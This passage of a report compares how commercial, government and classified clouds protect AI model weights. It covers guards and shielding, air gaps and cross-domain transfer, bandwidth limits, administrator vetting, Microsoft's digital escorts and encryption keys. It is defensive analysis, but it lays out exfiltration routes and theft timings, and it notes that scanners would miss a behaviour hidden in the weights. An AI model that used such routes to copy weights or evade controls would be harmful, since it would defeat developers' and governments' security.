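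AWS and Microsoft escort visitors at their commercial data centres. At a classified site, anyone without a clearance for everything on the system may need an escort, even a technician who comes every week. Thiergart and colleagues go further in a draft that proposes having two authorised people present at all times in any room with a network path to protected weights. This would make theft by a lone insider much harder, but every repair would need more staff. No public account describes a hyperscaler applying such a rule to a whole server hall, commercial or classified.

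### What emissions can reveal, and when shielding is required

Electronic equipment gives off radio waves as the currents inside it change, and it draws more or less power depending on the work it is doing. If these signals vary with the data being processed, an eavesdropper with a sensitive receiver or access to the power line may be able to reconstruct some of that data. In 1985 the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck showed that modified television equipment could reconstruct what was on a computer screen from its radio emissions. Protections against this kind of eavesdropping, known as TEMPEST countermeasures, include metal shielding in the walls to keep radio signals in and equipment that smooths the power supply.

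The risk to weights depends on how fast the signals leak data. At a thousand bits per second, an eavesdropper would need about 250 years to recover a one-terabyte model, and even at a million bits per second it would take three months. A 256-bit encryption key would take a quarter of a second at the slower rate. Keys are therefore the likelier target, although the thief would also need a copy of the weights that the key could decrypt. Eavesdropping on a server hall is also hard because thousands of similar chips emit overlapping signals, which weaken before they reach the fence. An attacker who had tampered with the hardware could make a component transmit deliberately, and shielding would help against that too.

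Accounts of when a SCIF needs shielding conflict, mainly because the government's requirements have been changing. Traditionally, a certified TEMPEST specialist reviews the risks to each SCIF and decides what shielding it needs, according to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*. The magazine adds that the construction recommended under ICD 705 does not reach the performance in NSA 94-106, the National Security Agency's specification for shielded rooms. The Security Industry Association therefore overstates the protection, at least for SCIFs without full shielding, when it describes a finished SCIF as a metal cage "immune to even the most sophisticated eavesdropping techniques." The Navy is stricter and has required shielding material since July 2023 in new SCIFs and in existing ones when they are renovated, according to Adamo Security, a SCIF builder.

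In January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence ordered all SCIFs to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028, according to the Security Industry Association. Stolley (2025) wrote in *Leasing SCIF Space*, a law firm's alert, that the update made radio shielding and TEMPEST measures compulsory, and expected many existing SCIFs to need a complete rebuild. On 4 May 2026 the Center withdrew the requirement for compliance plans. Cushman & Wakefield says the 2021 specification still applies and a revision is on the way. Its account is probably the best guide because it deals directly with the withdrawal. By that account, shielding outside the Navy still depends on the risk review, though the coming revision may make it compulsory.

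This review applies to SCIFs. For other systems, a control in NIST's catalogue bases protection against emissions on national policy and the data's classification, so a Secret region may also have some TEMPEST measures. The amount of shielding in any Secret region is not public.

Commercial auditors seldom test for emissions because the standards they apply don't require it, so a data centre could pass every audit it faces without having its emissions measured. NIST leaves its emissions controls out of its ordinary baselines, including the high-impact baseline on which FedRAMP High is built. AWS's list of what outside auditors may do on site covers disk disposal, camera footage, entrances, hallways, door controls and equipment, but doesn't mention emissions. Testing would also require specialist receivers and skills that an accounting firm is unlikely to have.

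### Protected cabling

A cable between two secure rooms may run through space that uncleared people can enter. The government instruction CNSSI 7003 covers protected distribution systems, which are cable runs protected by hardened conduit or tamper alarms. These systems usually allow classified data to travel unencrypted over a short distance. The instruction covers more than compartmented intelligence, so it can also apply at Secret sites.

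Thiergart and colleagues want such cabling for all traffic that leaves the secure area around the weights, even when it is encrypted. The hyperscalers' descriptions of their commercial sites don't mention it. Google relies on encryption between data centres. This protects the content of the traffic if the keys are safe, but an intruder could still reach the cable.

### Verdicts

None of these practices is optional, because a hyperscaler's commercial customers share its buildings and cannot choose the fence or the guards.

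| Practice | Verdict | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Guards, fences, cameras and intrusion alarms | Standard | All three hyperscalers, though AWS's perimeter varies by site |
| A second proof of identity, and access limited to part of the building | Standard | All three |
| Time-limited access and escorts for visitors | Standard at AWS and Microsoft | Google's descriptions are less specific |
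| Biometrics and metal detection | Standard at Google and Microsoft | AWS lists neither |
| One-person doors | Standard at Google | Some layers only |
| Erasing or destroying old disks | Standard | All three; on-site destruction varies |
| Entry for US citizens only | Government-only | AWS GovCloud, for example |
| Government-approved secure rooms | Government-only | SCIFs for compartmented intelligence; other approved rooms are enough for Secret data |
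| Ban on wireless devices | Government-only | SCIFs, with some exceptions |
| TEMPEST shielding | Government-only | Where a risk review calls for it; new and renovated Navy SCIFs |
| Protected cabling | Government-only | Classified cable runs through less secure space |
| Two people present at all times near weights | In neither | Proposed by Thiergart and colleagues; some classified sites may do it unannounced |

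## What does an air gap change, and how does anything cross it?

A thief who copies weights over a network doesn't have to get past the fence or the guards. Defending against that depends on which networks can reach the machines and how much data can leave through them. Commercial regions connect to the internet, and each customer decides how much traffic to let through. Classified regions don't connect to the internet, but software and AI models still have to get into them, and an attacker may be able to use the same routes.

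### Private networks in a commercial region

A customer in a commercial region gets a private virtual network. The provider's software keeps the customer's traffic separate from other customers' traffic, even when they share cables and switches. According to an AWS white paper first published in 2021 (AWS, 2024), the customer chooses the network's addresses, subnets (subdivisions), routes and gateways to the outside, and sets two layers of filters, called security groups and access control lists.

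A careful developer can isolate weights quite tightly by putting the machines that hold them in a subnet with no route to the internet. Its staff can reach those machines through an encrypted tunnel or over AWS Direct Connect, a dedicated line from the developer's premises. The line avoids the public internet, but AWS doesn't encrypt it unless the customer asks.

The weak point is outbound traffic. A new AWS security group allows all of it until the customer narrows the rule, so an intruder on a machine with a route to the internet can send files anywhere. Even after the customer narrows the rule, anyone with enough rights in the account can widen it again.

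A physical device would be harder to switch off remotely, but AWS doesn't let customers put their own hardware in its data centres. A developer could install a one-way device or a bandwidth limiter at its own end of a dedicated line, but that wouldn't cover the region's other exits.

### Separate accounts in a government region

Government regions separate the accounts as well as the machines. According to AWS, credentials for GovCloud and its ordinary regions aren't interchangeable. AWS also checks that each new GovCloud customer is a US entity. Azure Government has its own web addresses and sign-in service. A thief who steals a developer's ordinary cloud password therefore can't use it to open the developer's government account, unless someone has reused it there.

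A thief with the right government credentials can still sign in over the internet, unless the customer has restricted where users can sign in from. Data can also cross fairly easily. AWS describes using DataSync, its file-transfer service, to copy files from a commercial region into GovCloud. The transfer software runs on the commercial side, and the procedure involves no cross-domain solution (a guarded device between networks of different classification).

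Microsoft says Azure and Azure Government have the same security controls. It describes the extra protection in Azure Government as a contractual promise to store data in the United States and to limit potential access to screened US persons. Azure Government lacks some security features, including Advanced Threat Protection for two of Azure's database services. For weights, the network of a government region seems only slightly safer than that of a well-configured commercial one.

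### Classified regions and the networks that reach them

Classified regions are much more isolated. Under the Defense Department rules that Microsoft quotes, an IL6 cloud may connect only to the Secret network, SIPRNet. Microsoft says agencies without a direct connection can extend their own networks to Azure Government Secret over private lines. Contractors who use AWS's Top Secret cloud work from secure rooms with government-approved connections. AWS names one company, Westway, that offers such rooms in Virginia, Missouri and Colorado.

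An air-gapped region is part of a large classified network, such as SIPRNet, which serves military offices around the world. An attacker who took over a computer on that network could try to reach the cloud from there. The gap separates the whole network from the internet. It still shuts out nearly all criminals, and it forces a foreign intelligence service to get into the classified network before it can attack the region.

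### How an update or a model gets in

Cross-domain solutions come in two main forms. A one-way transfer device, or data diode, uses a single strand of optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so nothing can travel back along the fibre. A data guard allows traffic in both directions and checks everything that passes against a set of rules. It is typically a hardened server with a separate network card for each network.

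Both differ from a firewall mainly in how much they check and how they handle uncertain content. AWS says they combine virus scanning, logging and deep content inspection, and block anything suspect or unrecognised. AWS sells this as a service called Diode, which moves files and compiled code into its classified regions. When AWS wrote its paper, commercial companies could use Diode only to supply data or services to the US government.

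A software update would cross roughly as follows, though details vary between systems:

1. The provider builds and tests the update on the unclassified side, and signs it so that others can check where it came from.
2. Staff place the file in a storage area that the cross-domain service can read. Diode uses Amazon's ordinary object storage for this.
3. The service scans the file and compares it with the approved rules.
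4. If the file passes, the service sends it across. On a true one-way link the receiver can't report an error or ask for a missing piece, so the sender has to include spare data or send the file more than once.
5. Staff on the classified side check the signature, test the update and install it.

Officials have to approve the cross-domain system that moves data across the air gap, as well as the cloud itself. Diode went through the intelligence community's risk process, ICD 503, and an assessment by a joint test team. Changing a cross-domain system's rules after it is approved can put that approval at risk, so a new file format may delay a transfer for much longer than the copying takes.

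Some organisations still carry discs by hand. Mohseni (2025) reported in *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* that DISA had approval to move software from IL5 to IL6 through AWS's cross-domain solution. Before that, moving data between the unclassified and classified sides often meant burning CDs. That would be impractical for a large model, since one terabyte would fill more than 1,400 CDs.

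Neither AWS nor Microsoft seems to have published how a particular model got into a classified region. Inspecting the weights is harder than moving them, which should take only hours per terabyte over a fast link. A scanner can check that a weights file has the right format and contains no executable code, but it can't interpret the trillion or so numbers that make up the rest, so it would almost certainly miss a hidden behaviour that someone had trained into the model.

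Encryption makes this worse, because a scanner can't read an encrypted file and may reject it. The developer would then have to leave a readable copy on the unclassified side while the scan runs. That copy needs as much protection as the original, and someone has to delete it afterwards.

### Delay and missing services

According to Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure* (2026), GPT-5.2 reached the company's Secret and Top Secret clouds on 15 January 2026. That was about five weeks after OpenAI released it to the public. GPT-5.6 took longer to reach Azure Government, which has no air gap. Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that OpenAI planned to release it publicly on 9 July 2026. Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026) announced it for Azure Government on 9 September,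 two months after the planned release.

Two cases suggest that an air gap needn't add more than a few weeks when the customer and the provider both care about speed, though they can't establish a typical delay. Microsoft says that government demand for GPT-5.2 led it to speed up the release. A company without such backing could wait much longer. AWS says its partners have cut the time AI companies need to prepare for classified compliance from over a year to a few months. AWS is promoting the programme it describes, and its figures cover only the preparation.

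Clouds for more sensitive data also offer fewer services. AWS's *DoD CC SRG* lists its services by Impact Level. Bedrock, which runs AI models for customers, is available at every level up to IL6. Bedrock AgentCore, which runs AI agents, is available only up to IL5, and a few services, such as the database Aurora DSQL, are authorised only in the ordinary US regions. Microsoft doesn't publish a feature list for its air-gapped clouds and tells customers to ask their account team. Sanfilippo (2024) warns in *Azure Government*, an analyst's note updated in August 2026, that the arrival of new services isn't entirely predictable even in the unclassified government cloud.

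For an AI developer, these gaps would probably be a bigger problem than the wait for a finished model. Researchers change their training code many times a day and constantly download outside software. If each change needed a scan and an approval, work would become extremely slow, so the developer would have to move most of its tools and staff inside the gap.

### Google's air-gapped product

Private organisations can get an air gap by installing Google's portable cloud on their own premises. According to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped frequently asked questions*, a production system can start at four racks, and Google or a trusted partner can run it. An evaluation configuration starts at $300,000 a month. Gemini, Google's family of AI models, became generally available on it to enterprises as well as governments in August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands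 on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025).

Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped never needs to contact Google. According to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, someone downloads the software on a connected machine, copies it to a portable drive and carries it inside. Staff then compare the file's checksum, a short number computed from its contents, with the one Google published. For the smaller appliance version, staff download the files and move them to a laptop that performs the upgrade, according to Google Cloud's *Update and patch device*.

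A matching checksum shows that the file is the one Google published, if the published checksum is genuine. It wouldn't reveal tampering at Google before publication. Google accepts either SHA-256 or MD5 checksums, and SHA-256 is the better choice because researchers have known since 2004 how to create two different files with the same MD5 checksum. Creating a file that matches the MD5 checksum of someone else's existing file is much harder.

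A model's owner gives up some control over the weights when they go into a disconnected system. Google offers Gemini in both connected and air-gapped versions. The connected version requires a continuous signal between Google and the machines running Gemini, which shut down if the signal stops for more than 30 minutes. An air-gapped system can't depend on such a signal, so Google presumably can't shut down a stolen or misused copy remotely. The air gap protects the customer's data from outsiders, including Google, but Google has to rely partly on the customer to keep its weights safe.

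### Links between sites

A classified region is usually linked to others, and a line between two distant regions must cross unguarded land. All three hyperscalers encrypt traffic between their commercial data centres as standard. For classified traffic, the government requires NSA-approved encryption, often from a device the agency has certified as Type 1.

An inline encryptor sits where the line leaves a secure site and encrypts everything that goes out. A second one decrypts the traffic at the far end. Someone who taps the cable between them can see how much data is flowing and when, but can't read it.

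Thiergart and colleagues set the minimum for AI developers at Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US standard for encryption hardware. They rank Type 1 devices higher, but only the government and its contractors can get them. They therefore recommend that a private developer put two encryptors from different suppliers in series at each end, so that a flaw in one wouldn't expose the traffic. The idea comes from an NSA principle called the Rule of Two.

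Even so, they list it as an open question whether any long-distance link can withstand a state attacker. Their draft forbids direct network links between the isolated enclaves that hold weights, and sends large transfers by encrypted drive. This would make training across several sites very awkward. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft connects distant data centres by dedicated fibre to train one model across them in nearly real time. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could exchange training updates once a day on physical media.

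Encryption also does not stop an intruder who is already inside one site from using the link to reach the others.

### How fast could the weights leave?

A limit on outbound bandwidth works on a different principle from a filter. A filter tries to recognise stolen data, while a limit slows everything down, including theft that nobody has noticed. The time needed is the size of the file in bits divided by the speed of the connection. One terabyte is eight trillion bits:

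| Outbound speed | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 80 seconds |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours |
| 32 Mbit/s | 2.9 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days |
| 10 kbit/s | 25 years |

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that an intruder who controls the software can't raise it. They would set it according to the size of the model and the attackers the developer expects. Guo and Tomlinson also mention that some high-security AI data centres can limit the speed of their gateways, and some developers have begun to adopt their own limits.

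A public service can't set a low limit on outgoing data, because it has to send answers to its users. Suppose a popular model produces a million tokens a second in total. At about four bytes of text per token, that is four megabytes, or 32 megabits, a second. A limit high enough for this traffic would also let a terabyte out in about three days. A thief who used only a tenth of that capacity, to keep customers from noticing, would need about a month.

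Compressing the answers doesn't slow theft enough. A service could send each token as a number of about 18 bits and turn it back into text outside the protected area. The bandwidth limit could then fall to 18 megabits a second, but stealing the weights would still take only about five days.

A bandwidth limit is much more practical for a model that only a developer's own staff use. At 250 kilobits a second, stealing the weights would take a year, but the model could still send nearly 8,000 tokens a second, enough for about 150 simultaneous answers at 50 tokens a second each. To reduce traffic further, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer, or keeping data-intensive systems inside the protected area so that their traffic never crosses the boundary.

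The limit works only if the weights are far larger than the data that legitimately leaves and the limit covers every exit. A thief can weaken the first condition by shrinking the weights. At half a byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model is half a terabyte, which halves all the times in the table. Limiting the main gateway would achieve little if the backup system or the management network could still send data out at full speed.

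Providers don't advertise such a limit for either kind of cloud. A classified region has no internet traffic to limit, but a limit would still slow a thief copying weights to another computer on the classified network.

### What an air gap leaves open

An air gap removes remote paths from the internet, but an insider can still copy a file to a drive. Searches at the door then matter more than the network. Administrators can copy files more easily than most insiders because their job may include moving them.

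Portable drives are a particular weakness because a disconnected system can't do without them, and a drive used to bring in an update could also be used to take weights out. One remedy is to let drives in but never out, and to destroy them inside after use. One-way links are better still, because they transfer data without a drive that a thief could carry out.

An attacker can also tamper with an update before it crosses. If the attacker has broken into the company that builds the software, the update will carry a valid signature and staff will install it. The attacker could also rehearse on the commercial version of the cloud, which shares most of its code with the air-gapped version. Malicious firmware is the worst case because, as Guo and Tomlinson note, it runs beneath the operating system and can survive both reinstalling the system and replacing the disk.

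Malicious code inside an air-gapped network still has trouble stealing anything. It can't contact its makers or send them a terabyte over the internet, so it needs an accomplice, a drive that is leaving the site, or some other hidden channel. An attacker who wants the weights must therefore succeed twice, once to get in and once to get the weights out, which makes theft much harder for most attackers. A state that can recruit an employee may manage both at once, and people have taken secrets out of isolated networks before. Sabotage is easier than theft because code that damages a model doesn't have to send anything back.

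An air gap can also leave known flaws unpatched for longer, because security fixes have to cross it like any other update. But fewer attackers can reach those flaws, so the trade-off seems worthwhile for model weights.

### Verdicts

| Practice | Verdict | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Separate virtual network for each customer | Standard | All commercial regions |
| Encryption between the provider's data centres | Standard | All three hyperscalers |
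| Dedicated private line to the cloud | Optional | AWS Direct Connect and Azure ExpressRoute, for example |
| Strict outbound filtering | Optional | The customer sets the rules |
| Separate government accounts and sign-in | Government-only | AWS GovCloud and Azure Government |
| Air gap | Government-only in hyperscalers' regions; optional from Google | Classified regions; Google's product on the customer's premises |
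| Cross-domain solution or one-way link run by the cloud provider | Government-only | AWS Diode, for example |
| NSA-certified encryptors between sites | Government-only | Classified links; government and contractors only |
| Two encryptors in series from different suppliers | In neither | Proposed by Thiergart and colleagues; some classified links may use them |
| Hardware limit on outbound bandwidth | In neither | Proposed by Thiergart and colleagues; some developers limit their own systems |

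## Who can administer the machines?

An air gap does little to restrain the people who run the machines inside it. These administrators have privileged access, which means they can change systems and so may be able to reach the data on them. In a rented cloud, some administrators work for the provider and others for the customer.

The customer's staff usually have more direct access to the weights than the provider's staff. A researcher with permission to read the storage that holds a checkpoint can copy it without the provider's help. Cloud companies sell tools to guard against this, such as temporary permissions, but the customer has to set them up, along with some of the logs. AWS records administrative actions automatically, but it records who reads individual files in object storage only if the customer turns that on and pays for it. A developer who kept the default settings might have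 no record of someone downloading a checkpoint.

A developer has less influence over the provider's staff than over its own, because it doesn't hire them and sees little of what they do. In its rules for military clouds, DISA warns that provider staff could gain access to customer data through their duties, even though they normally have no approval to see it.

### Temporary access in commercial regions

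Microsoft and Google try to avoid giving engineers standing access to customers' systems. They use just-in-time access, which gives an engineer particular rights for a limited time. The details vary, but a request goes roughly like this:

1. The engineer asks for access to a particular system and gives a reason, usually a support ticket or a fault.
2. A second person approves the request, or software approves it automatically if it is routine.
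3. The engineer signs in with a hardware key or smart card.
4. The system grants the rights, often for a few hours, and then removes them.
5. Logs record what the engineer did, so that someone else can review it.

An intruder who takes over an engineer's account at a random moment will probably find that it has no useful rights. The hardware key makes the takeover harder because it responds only to the genuine sign-in page, so a fake page can't capture anything the attacker could reuse. But the key doesn't stop an attacker who takes over the engineer's computer after sign-in, and none of these steps stops an engineer with a legitimate task from misusing their access.

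Approval by a second person is more useful against a dishonest engineer, but its value depends on what that person approves. Approving a session means trusting whatever the engineer types for the next few hours. Approving each command is stricter, but it helps only if the approver understands the command. Google requires a second person for some sensitive actions and prefers to change its live systems through automated tools that have been reviewed. No hyperscaler publicly describes requiring approval for every administrative command. NIST includes dual authorisation in its control catalogue but leaves it out of its standard baselines, even the high-impact one.

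Session logs can show who copied a file and when, but only after the fact. They may deter employees who expect to be caught, but a foreign agent who plans to leave the country might not care, and the developer can't get stolen weights back.

These internal controls are standard, but the evidence for them is mostly the companies' own descriptions and the samples that SOC 2 auditors check. Customers can also buy or switch on a service that lets them approve the provider's access themselves. With Microsoft's Customer Lockbox, a support engineer who needs to see customer data sends the customer a request, which lapses if nobody answers within four days. Google sells a similar service called Access Approval.

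Customer Lockbox provides a check on routine support by requiring the customer's approval, but it covers only certain services, and Microsoft can bypass it in emergencies or when the law compels access. The customer sees the stated reason for a request but must trust the engineer to keep to it.

### AWS servers that no operator can log in to

AWS launched Nitro, the hardware and software beneath its modern rented servers, in 2017. In an older design, an administrator could log in to the software that runs customers' virtual machines and might be able to read those machines' memory. Nitro moves networking, storage and management onto dedicated hardware and leaves a small hypervisor to divide the server among customers.

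According to the AWS documentation, Nitro hosts have no mechanism for any person or system to log in or read a customer's memory. Maintenance staff, even if bribed, can use only a limited set of commands, which AWS authenticates and logs, and none of them returns customer data.

In late 2022, AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review Nitro's architecture and specific claims AWS had made about its administrative commands (Redford, 2023, *Public Report*). AWS (2026) said in a presentation that the review confirmed all of these claims. It also said it had written the operator restrictions into its service terms, so a customer would have a contractual claim if AWS broke them.

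The review is good evidence that the design makes sense, but weaker evidence about the servers running today, because it is more than three years old and an architecture review doesn't check every machine. AWS also paid for it. The company has since checked newer isolation software with mathematical proof, which can rule out some kinds of programming error.

AWS goes too far in concluding that no operator can bypass these protections. AWS engineers write and release Nitro's software, so a group of them who controlled that process could presumably add a command that reads memory. They would have to get malicious code through review and release, which is much harder than logging in to a server and copying a file. The protection therefore depends partly on how many people must approve a new version.

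The Nitro documentation covers the server's memory, its local encrypted storage and the encrypted network drives attached to it. It doesn't mention object storage, where most checkpoints end up and where the encryption keys matter more. Nitro also doesn't stop the developer's own administrators from using the weights, because the system is designed to let them.

### Citizenship, investigations and clearances

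Government clouds add rules about who may become an operator. DISA's January 2025 guide set these minimums for provider staff:

| Impact Level | Who may have access | Minimum background investigation | Sign-in for administrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Anyone | Tier 1 | More than one factor |
| IL4 | US citizens, nationals and other "US persons", such as permanent residents | Tier 2 | More than one factor; DISA prefers a hardware token |
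| IL5 | The same | Tier 2, or Tier 4 for access to customer data | A hardware token used only for the government infrastructure |
| IL6 | US citizens | Tier 3 and a Secret clearance, or Tier 5 if the job could affect the whole government | A token issued for SIPRNet |

InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), a vendor's account of the edition dated 30 June 2026, says that a Tier 3 investigation is now the minimum for everyone with access to systems at IL4 to IL6. The new edition also counts all these staff as administrators, whatever their job title. Providers can't order these investigations on their own schedule, so InfusionPoints expects them to record the gaps and agree interim arrangements with officials. Some staff at IL4 and IL5 may therefore not meet the new minimum yet.

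Citizenship rules exclude the people a foreign government could most easily pressure through its own laws. They do not protect against a citizen who wants money or has a grievance, or ensure that administrators are skilled.

Background investigators look for past behaviour that suggests a risk. A Tier 3 investigation relies mostly on criminal, credit, employment and education records. A Tier 5 investigation, used for Top Secret clearances, adds interviews with the applicant and people who know them. Investigators can find undeclared debts, false job histories and some foreign contacts, but they are unlikely to identify a spy with a clean record or predict who will later become a spy. A clearance is the government's decision, based on the investigation, that a person is eligible for access to classified information, but the person still needs a reason to see any particular piece of it.

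The government used to repeat these investigations every five or ten years. It now uses continuous vetting, in which automated checks of criminal, financial and travel records alert officials soon after a change such as an arrest or a sudden debt. These checks would not detect a recruited employee who breaks no other laws and hides the payments.

Insider-threat programmes cover behaviour at work. The government requires companies with facility clearances to run these programmes, which combine reports from colleagues with monitoring of users on classified systems. The monitoring can detect unusual downloads, or someone opening files unrelated to their job. Misuse will be hard to detect among administrators whose ordinary work includes copying checkpoints.

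In commercial regions, hyperscalers run their own employment checks and have teams that look for insider threats, but they don't publish enough about either to allow a close comparison. They also can't grant clearances or search government records as investigators do.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025 ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation, reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems for nearly a decade. The systems held data at IL4 and IL5, including material that directly supports military operations. Department rules barred foreign persons from access, so Microsoft placed cleared US citizens, called digital escorts, between the engineers and the cloud.

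Microsoft chose this arrangement largely because of cost. Defense Department officials had raised the possibility of hiring US citizens to maintain the federal cloud. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who dealt with them, told ProPublica that the labour costs would have made the move to the cloud too expensive, and that escorts were "the path of least resistance". A former Microsoft employee who worked on security strategy said they had opposed using escorts because it was too risky. Microsoft began using them around 2016.

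An engineer would file a ticket, and an escort in the United States would pick it up and join a video call. The engineer would briefly describe the job, such as updating a firewall or fixing a bug, and send the commands. The escort would paste them into the federal cloud after limited inspection.

The escorts often couldn't tell what the commands did. In January 2025, Insight Global, a contractor that employed some of them, advertised an escort job starting at $18 an hour. The job mainly required a Secret clearance, and technical skills were only preferred. An escort there said the company's team of about 50 handled hundreds of interactions a month with Microsoft staff in China. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said escorts "would have no idea" if a script with a harmless name like "fix_servers.sh" was malicious.

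Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, and that it trained the escorts for the work. It also cited monitoring, automated code reviews and an internal process called Lockbox, in which a US-based employee reviews the request. Pradeep Nair, a former vice-president who helped develop the model, considered the remaining risk minimal. These safeguards would make some attacks harder. But the Insight Global escort thought reviewers would eventually catch a malicious update, perhaps only after it had done damage, which would be too late to prevent the theft of weights.

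ProPublica didn't establish that any engineer had attacked a government system, and said it was difficult to know whether any had. The case is therefore evidence of a serious weakness, but no theft is known to have occurred.

Officials had also approved the arrangement, apparently without understanding it. In February 2025, Microsoft gave DISA a 125-page security plan, which ProPublica later obtained. The plan described screened operators escorting "non-screened personnel" but did not mention that those personnel could be foreigners working abroad. Microsoft had demonstrated the process to Kratos, the assessor it paid, and not directly to federal officials. DISA accepted the plan. An assessor can confirm that a control exists as described even when the official who approves it misunderstands what it involves.

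The rules then changed in several steps:

- In July 2025 Microsoft said it had stopped using engineers in China to support Defense Department clouds.
- In August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal letter of concern to Microsoft, an outside audit and a separate investigation into possible harm, according to the Defense Department's *Pentagon Halts Chinese Coders Affecting DOD Cloud Systems*. He also told all the Department's software vendors to end any Chinese involvement in its cloud systems.
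- In September the Department limited foreign support to "personnel from non-adversarial countries", as ProPublica reported. Escorts must now be technically qualified in the system concerned. Logs must identify both people, give their countries of origin and record the commands.
- In December President Trump signed a law that bars people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from direct or indirect access to the Department's clouds, according to ProPublica. It also requires yearly briefings to Congress. The Pentagon did not reply when ProPublica asked about the status of the audit and investigation.
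- The June 2026 edition of DISA's guide allows escorts for people such as cleaners and repair staff who have no electronic access. InfusionPoints reads it as ruling out escorts as a substitute for eligibility when someone provides technical support electronically.

The changes don't ban all foreign engineers. According to ProPublica, Hegseth had written that engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access the Department's systems, but the September rule still allowed some foreign engineers to work under escort. If InfusionPoints, a vendor, is interpreting the June 2026 edition correctly, it removes most of that exception.

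Accounts of the December law also differ on whom it covers. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), a market analysis, says the law bars citizens of the listed countries even when a US citizen supervises them. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) says it bars people physically located in certain countries. Only the first description would cover a Chinese citizen working in Seattle, and only the second would cover an American working in Shanghai.

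The law also covers only the Defense Department. Microsoft confirmed to ProPublica that it had used similar escorting in its Government Community Cloud, which serves other public bodies. Commercial customers have no comparable rule. Microsoft has large operations in India, China and the European Union, so an AI developer using an ordinary Azure region can't assume that everyone who maintains it works in the United States.

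### Restricting the operator's power or choosing the operator

Nitro limits what any operator can do, while clearances limit who may be an operator. As a rough illustration, suppose 200 people could each copy a model alone, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of agreeing to steal it. The chance that at least one agrees is about 18% a year. Vetting that halved each person's chance of agreeing would reduce the total to about 10%. If theft required two of the 200 to cooperate, the chance that at least two agreed would be under 2% without the vetting and about 0.5% with it.

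These figures are invented, and they assume that people decide independently. A state agency that recruited one employee might ask that person to suggest a second, which would make the two-person figures too optimistic. The calculation still suggests that limiting what one person can do helps more than making a large group more trustworthy on average. Reducing the number of people with access helps in a similar way.

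A single software flaw can remove the limits on every administrator's power at once. These limits also depend on the smaller group of people who design and update the system, so vetting matters most for that group. In an air-gapped region, many of them may be employees without security clearances who work on the commercial version and never sign in to the classified one.

Classified regions probably combine the two approaches, though the public evidence is indirect. DISA expects an IL6 cloud to be a close copy of the commercial one, so AWS's Secret Region presumably has Nitro's restrictions as well as cleared staff. DISA's January 2025 guide doesn't require just-in-time access at IL6, but providers that use it must have a supervising administrator who has passed a Tier 5 investigation and a subordinate who has passed a Tier 3. The NSA announced a two-person rule for its system administrators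 in 2013, after Edward Snowden, a contractor and cleared administrator, took large numbers of its files. It is not publicly known whether a similar rule applies in the hyperscalers' classified regions.

Combining them also creates a staffing problem. A classified region needs cleared staff who are available at all hours and skilled enough to check each other's work. If the engineer who best understands a fault has no clearance, the region's staff have to fix it from instructions, much as the digital escorts did. Citizenship and a clearance didn't equip those escorts to judge the commands they entered. A commercial region that gives operators no route to the data could protect model weights from the provider's staff better than an unclassified government region that relies mainly on screening.

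### Verdicts

| Practice | Verdict | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Just-in-time access and session logs for provider staff | Standard | Microsoft and Google; AWS logs its restricted maintenance commands |
| Hardware sign-in keys for provider staff | Standard at Google and Microsoft | DISA also requires hardware tokens at IL5 and IL6 |
| Second person's approval of sensitive access | Standard at Google and Microsoft | Software may approve routine requests |
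| Second person's approval of every command | In neither | Some classified sites may require it unannounced |
| No operator log-in to servers | Standard at AWS | Servers built on Nitro |
| Customer approval of support access | Optional | Microsoft Customer Lockbox and Google Access Approval |
| Temporary rights for the customer's own staff, and logs of file reads | Optional | The customer sets them up |
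| Citizenship or US-person rules for operators | Government-only | US persons at IL4 and IL5; citizens at IL6 and in GovCloud |
| Government background investigation | Government-only | Required depth rises with the Impact Level |
| Security clearance and continuous vetting | Government-only | Classified regions, and some staff in unclassified government regions |
| Government-mandated insider-threat programme | Government-only | Companies with facility clearances; hyperscalers also have their own teams |

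## Who holds the encryption keys?

An administrator who copies an encrypted checkpoint can't use it without the key. Encryption therefore lets a developer guard a few 32-byte keys, and control who may use them, instead of guarding terabytes of weights in many places. All three hyperscalers encrypt stored files by default. Customers can choose who manages the keys, and this choice affects which thieves the encryption stops.

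### One weight file, two layers of keys

Clouds normally use a data key to encrypt the file and a master key to encrypt the data key. The master key stays inside a hardware security module (HSM). With AWS's key service, storing and reading a file of weights works roughly like this:

1. The developer uploads the file, and the storage service requests a new data key from the key service.
2. The key service returns two copies of the data key, one readable and one encrypted under the master key.
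3. The storage service encrypts the weights with the readable copy, erases that copy, and keeps the encrypted one beside the file.
4. Later, a training server requests the file. The storage service sends the encrypted data key to the key service, which checks the request against a policy listing who may use the master key.
5. If the policy allows the request, the HSM decrypts the data key. The storage service then decrypts the weights and sends them to the server.

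The weights never pass through the HSM, because it would be far too slow to process a terabyte. The design also lets a developer destroy a master key to make every file protected by it unreadable, including forgotten backups. Copies that someone has already decrypted remain readable.

Encryption protects model weights if someone steals a disk. But an attacker who takes over an authorised account doesn't need to steal a key, because the cloud will decrypt the file on request, and only the access policy can block that request.

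### Four ways to manage the master key

| Arrangement | Who could decrypt the weights | If the key service fails |
|---|---|---|
| Provider-managed keys | Any account with permission to read the file | Nobody can read stored weights until the provider repairs it |
| Customer-managed keys | Accounts with permission for both the file and the key | The same |
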